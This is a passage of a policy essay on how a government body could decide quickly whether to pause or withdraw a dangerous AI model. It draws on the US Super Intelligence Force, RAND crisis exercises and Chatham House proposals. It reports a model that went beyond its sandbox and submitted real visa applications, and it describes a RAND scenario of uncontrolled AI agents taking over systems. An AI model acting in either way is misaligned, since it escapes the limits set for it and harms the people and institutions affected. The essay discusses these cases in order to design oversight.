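The officials who forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June 2026 had no emergency body to convene. On 4 October, President Trump announced a group that might eventually serve as one, the Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's term for AI. He did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

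### What the Super Intelligence Force does

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. Its vice-chairs are Emil Michael, a defence under secretary; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that they adopted a charter at their first official meeting, on 15 October. This began a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. They also asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. They discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

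The Force had already dealt with its first incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The Force responded that AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) points out that the Force's statement named no penalties.

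Michael is designing a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This would improve on what happened in June, when the White House heard about the Fable jailbreak almost by chance. In November the Force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

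So far, though, the Force makes policy rather than emergency decisions. Its leaders have not announced who would decide whether to withdraw a dangerous model, or under what law. No other American body has a publicly defined role of this kind either. Three agencies published guidance on AI incidents the day after the Force's first meeting, but it is voluntary. In December six companies promised the Force they would hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These pledges are also voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

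The Force also has to reconcile officials who disagree about regulation. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, while Michael worries that new rules would slow development. Clayton could benefit from this disagreement if he ran the debate as neutrally as Alexander George wanted. But Kupor said the whole group works under Trump's instruction not to hold up innovation, which puts anyone arguing for a withdrawal at a disadvantage.

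### How independent is the testing centre?

An emergency body would depend heavily on the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which rejected Anthropic's first fixes in June and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

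In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said the administration had asked officials at the centre, CAISI, to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. Testers who work near the president can reach him quickly in an emergency, but outsiders can't check whether anyone has changed the testers' conclusions while the results stay secret.

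### What RAND's players could not do

In spring 2025 the research organisation RAND began a series of exercises in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of one scenario. The groups had 11 to 14 members each, about 50 people in all. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and the other 33 analysts, 15 of them junior. One group consisted entirely of current or former officials, while another had only one.

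In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later, when investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading through the world's computer systems and had begun to take over factories. The agents had no known motives and did not communicate.

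The players' recommendations depended mainly on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| An uncontrolled AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

The government could not do all of these at once, so a wrong guess in the first hours could make the right response much harder. The players therefore looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. ExComm did not look for steps that would work whatever Khrushchev's motives were. But RAND told its players that the attacker was unknown, whereas Kennedy's advisers would have had to notice for themselves that they did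 not know Khrushchev's motives.

The players also found that the government lacked the technical means to act. All four groups wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but doubted that officials could. They wanted a team that could quickly analyse an AI model and trace its origin, but many players pointed out that most people with these skills work for AI companies. One group realised that the AI agents had probably compromised the communications it would need to coordinate a response.

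The groups also had no existing plans to use. The United States had not worked out how to find, track and shut down compromised systems, and all the groups wanted channels for international cooperation that would take too long to create during a crisis. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

These findings are a useful list of what experienced people thought was missing, but they don't show that having it would have led to better decisions. The runs also didn't compare group structures, since every group had a facilitator who played the national security adviser and drew out members' opinions. A better test of structure would give the same scenario to many groups, randomly assign a red team to half of them, and have outside judges score the recommendations without knowing which groups had a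 red team.

### Proposals for emergency powers

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance. Governments could then demand data quickly, restrict an AI system temporarily and contact other countries through prearranged channels. Courts and public scrutiny would limit these powers. The paper also proposes a formal role in crises for government AI safety institutes, and joint teams of experts from allied countries.

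The paper bases this advice on the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. It argues that governments did better where institutions with recognised expertise already existed. The paper mainly examines whether a crisis leads to lasting international rules, so these cases provide less evidence about how a small group should make decisions.

A separate 2025 RAND report covers emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system. It divides the response into detecting the problem, escalating it to people with authority, and containing it. China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, mentions AI security, and that April Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. Mentioning a risk in a plan gives ministries a reason to prepare, but it does not settle who can order a company to switch off a model at short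 notice.

### Nine design choices

The earlier crises suggest a possible design, but none of its parts has strong evidence behind it, because no one has tested them on real crisis groups under controlled conditions. In the table, evidence is "moderate" if several cases or experiments point the same way, and "weak" if there are only one or two relevant cases or the results conflict.

| Choice | Possible rule | Main precedent | Evidence |
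|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Seven members, each with a deputy who has full authority | The five-member war cabinets of 1940 and 1982 | Weak; the Suez committee was about as small |
| Members | Ministers for technology, security, foreign affairs and health, a law officer, the head of the testing centre, and someone who speaks for users | The attorney general on the Falklands committee; the voices missing from Johnson's circle | Weak |
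| Technical advice | Testers whom ministers cannot dismiss for an unwelcome finding | Japan's nuclear regulator in 2011; Ireland's bank regulators in 2008 | Moderate |
| Dissent | Two rival plans, a red team, and a leader who speaks last | ExComm on 19 October 1962; laboratory experiments | Moderate |
| Trigger | The group must meet once two separate teams have reproduced a serious failure | Germany's emergency brake | Weak |
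| Records | An official reads out the decision, reasons and objections before the meeting ends | Blair's unrecorded reasons over Iraq; the Signal chat about Yemen | Moderate |
| Confidential briefing | Opposition leaders hear the evidence before the decision, with a lawyer and a technical adviser | The Gang of Eight | Weak |
| Expiry | An order ends after seven days unless the group renews it, and after 28 days unless the legislature approves it | Germany's four-week ordinances; the War Powers Resolution | Weak |
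| Later review | An outside inquiry that can demand messages and test results | Inquiries into Fukushima and COVID-19 | Moderate for establishing facts, weak for improving the next response |

Members should have deputies because one absence can change a small group's decision, as Francis Pym's may have changed the decision to sink the Belgrano. Opposition leaders should receive briefings rather than a seat, since the 1940 coalition left no large party outside the government to question its decisions. AI companies should give evidence without joining the discussion, because they may gain from a rival's misfortune.

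The case for independent technical advice is more persuasive because it rests on failures in very different fields rather than similar ones. But researchers study failures more often than successes, so nobody knows how often well-advised governments also go wrong. British regulators misjudged RBS in 2008, and ministers recovered because they could still change the rescue. Even with good advice, officials therefore need to be able to reverse an emergency order.

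Experiments on dissent suggest that an emergency body should look for a member who really doubts the favoured plan before assigning anyone to attack it. If nobody does, a red team that has not worked on the case is next best. The body should also record what changed because of each objection, so that a dissenter does not become someone it routinely hears and ignores, as George Ball did.

A trigger needs legal force. German states did not apply the emergency brake consistently until it became federal law. The danger of an AI model is also harder to measure than the number of infections, so the trigger should require a meeting rather than the model's withdrawal. A false alarm would then take up only a few hours of officials' time.

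An expiry date must also take effect automatically. Presidents have largely avoided the War Powers Resolution's time limit by not taking the step that starts it.

### One decision in 24 hours

Suppose researchers find a way around the safeguards of a widely used AI model, which could let criminals use the model to attack hospital computers. Many hospitals use the same model to protect their systems. The model runs only on the developer's servers, so the developer can switch it off.

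| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | The testing centre receives the report, tries to reproduce the problem and asks the developer for its records |
| 10 a.m. | An allied country's testers reproduce it too, which meets the trigger |
| 11 a.m. | The group meets; each member gives facts that the others may not have, starting with the most junior, and nobody recommends anything yet |
| 11.30 a.m. | The technology minister, who has the legal power to act, decides whether to pause the model during testing |
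| Noon to 6 p.m. | Testers try the same attack on weaker models and check the developer's proposed fix; one team plans a full withdrawal and another plans to limit the model to vetted users |
| 6 p.m. | The teams criticise each other's plans for an hour each, and a red team attacks the evidence |
| 8 p.m. | The developer and a hospital representative give their views, while the foreign minister consults allies |
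| 9 p.m. | Opposition leaders hear the evidence and make any objections |
| 10 p.m. | Members state their preferences, the technology minister decides last, and an official reads out the record |
| 11 p.m. | The developer receives the order, the evidence and the conditions for lifting it; hospitals receive a warning |
| 6 a.m. | The order takes effect and the government publishes its reasons |
| 8 a.m. | A judge is available to hear an urgent challenge |

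The minister must first decide whether to pause the model before the tests are complete. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is real, in which case attackers would do 60 units of harm a day. Suppose also that taking the model offline would do 10 units of harm a day, and that six hours of testing would show whether the danger is real.

- Withdrawing the model for a week without testing costs 7 × 10 = 70 units.
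- Leaving it online during the tests has an expected cost of 0.2 × 60 × 0.25 = 3 units. Withdrawing it for the other 6.75 days only if the danger is real adds 0.2 × 10 × 6.75 = 13.5, for a total of 16.5.
- Pausing it during the tests costs 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 units, and the same 13.5 afterwards brings the total to 16.

Almost all the benefit comes from testing, and pausing makes little difference. But if attackers could do 600 units of harm a day, leaving the model online during the tests would raise the expected total to 43.5, so the minister should pause it at once. These figures are invented, and real tests may not give a clear answer in six hours. Even so, the example shows why the group needs both the power to order a short pause and testers who are ready to start.

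By 10 p.m. the tests might show that weaker models can't carry out the attack and that the developer's fix stops most but not all attempts. Limiting the model to vetted users would then probably be better than withdrawing it, because hospitals could keep using it. A group that had prepared only to withdraw the model might miss this option.

The timetable would be of little use if people had already downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because the developer could not take those copies back, even if ordered to. The group would have to spend the day warning hospitals and helping them repair their software.

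### Would a standing body make things worse?

An emergency body may start to find more emergencies. Officials can also turn temporary powers into permanent ones, as they began to do soon after withdrawing Anthropic's models.

This is a serious risk, but refusing to create a standing body would not prevent such orders, because the government withdrew those models without one. Officials would just have to improvise the procedure again. Expiry dates and a published record of how often the group has met and what it ordered would make overuse easier to see, but they could not stop it if a friendly legislature approved every renewal.

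Another objection is that crises go beyond what planners anticipate. Japan's emergency manuals did not cover several disasters happening at once, and Kupor argues that rigid rules about AI would quickly become obsolete. This is a good reason not to write a fixed list of dangerous capabilities into law, but a weaker argument against settling who decides, whom they must consult and when an order ends, because these rules depend much less on what the latest model can do.

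The 24-hour timetable would still fail in the second turn of RAND's scenario, when the members might not be able to phone each other. Engineers at AI companies and network operators would then have to act alone, as Masao Yoshida did at Fukushima. A government could authorise them in advance to disconnect systems, much as American presidents authorised some nuclear commanders to retaliate. Disconnecting a data centre is far easier to undo than a nuclear attack, but the more people have this authority, the more likely one of them is to use it by mistake.
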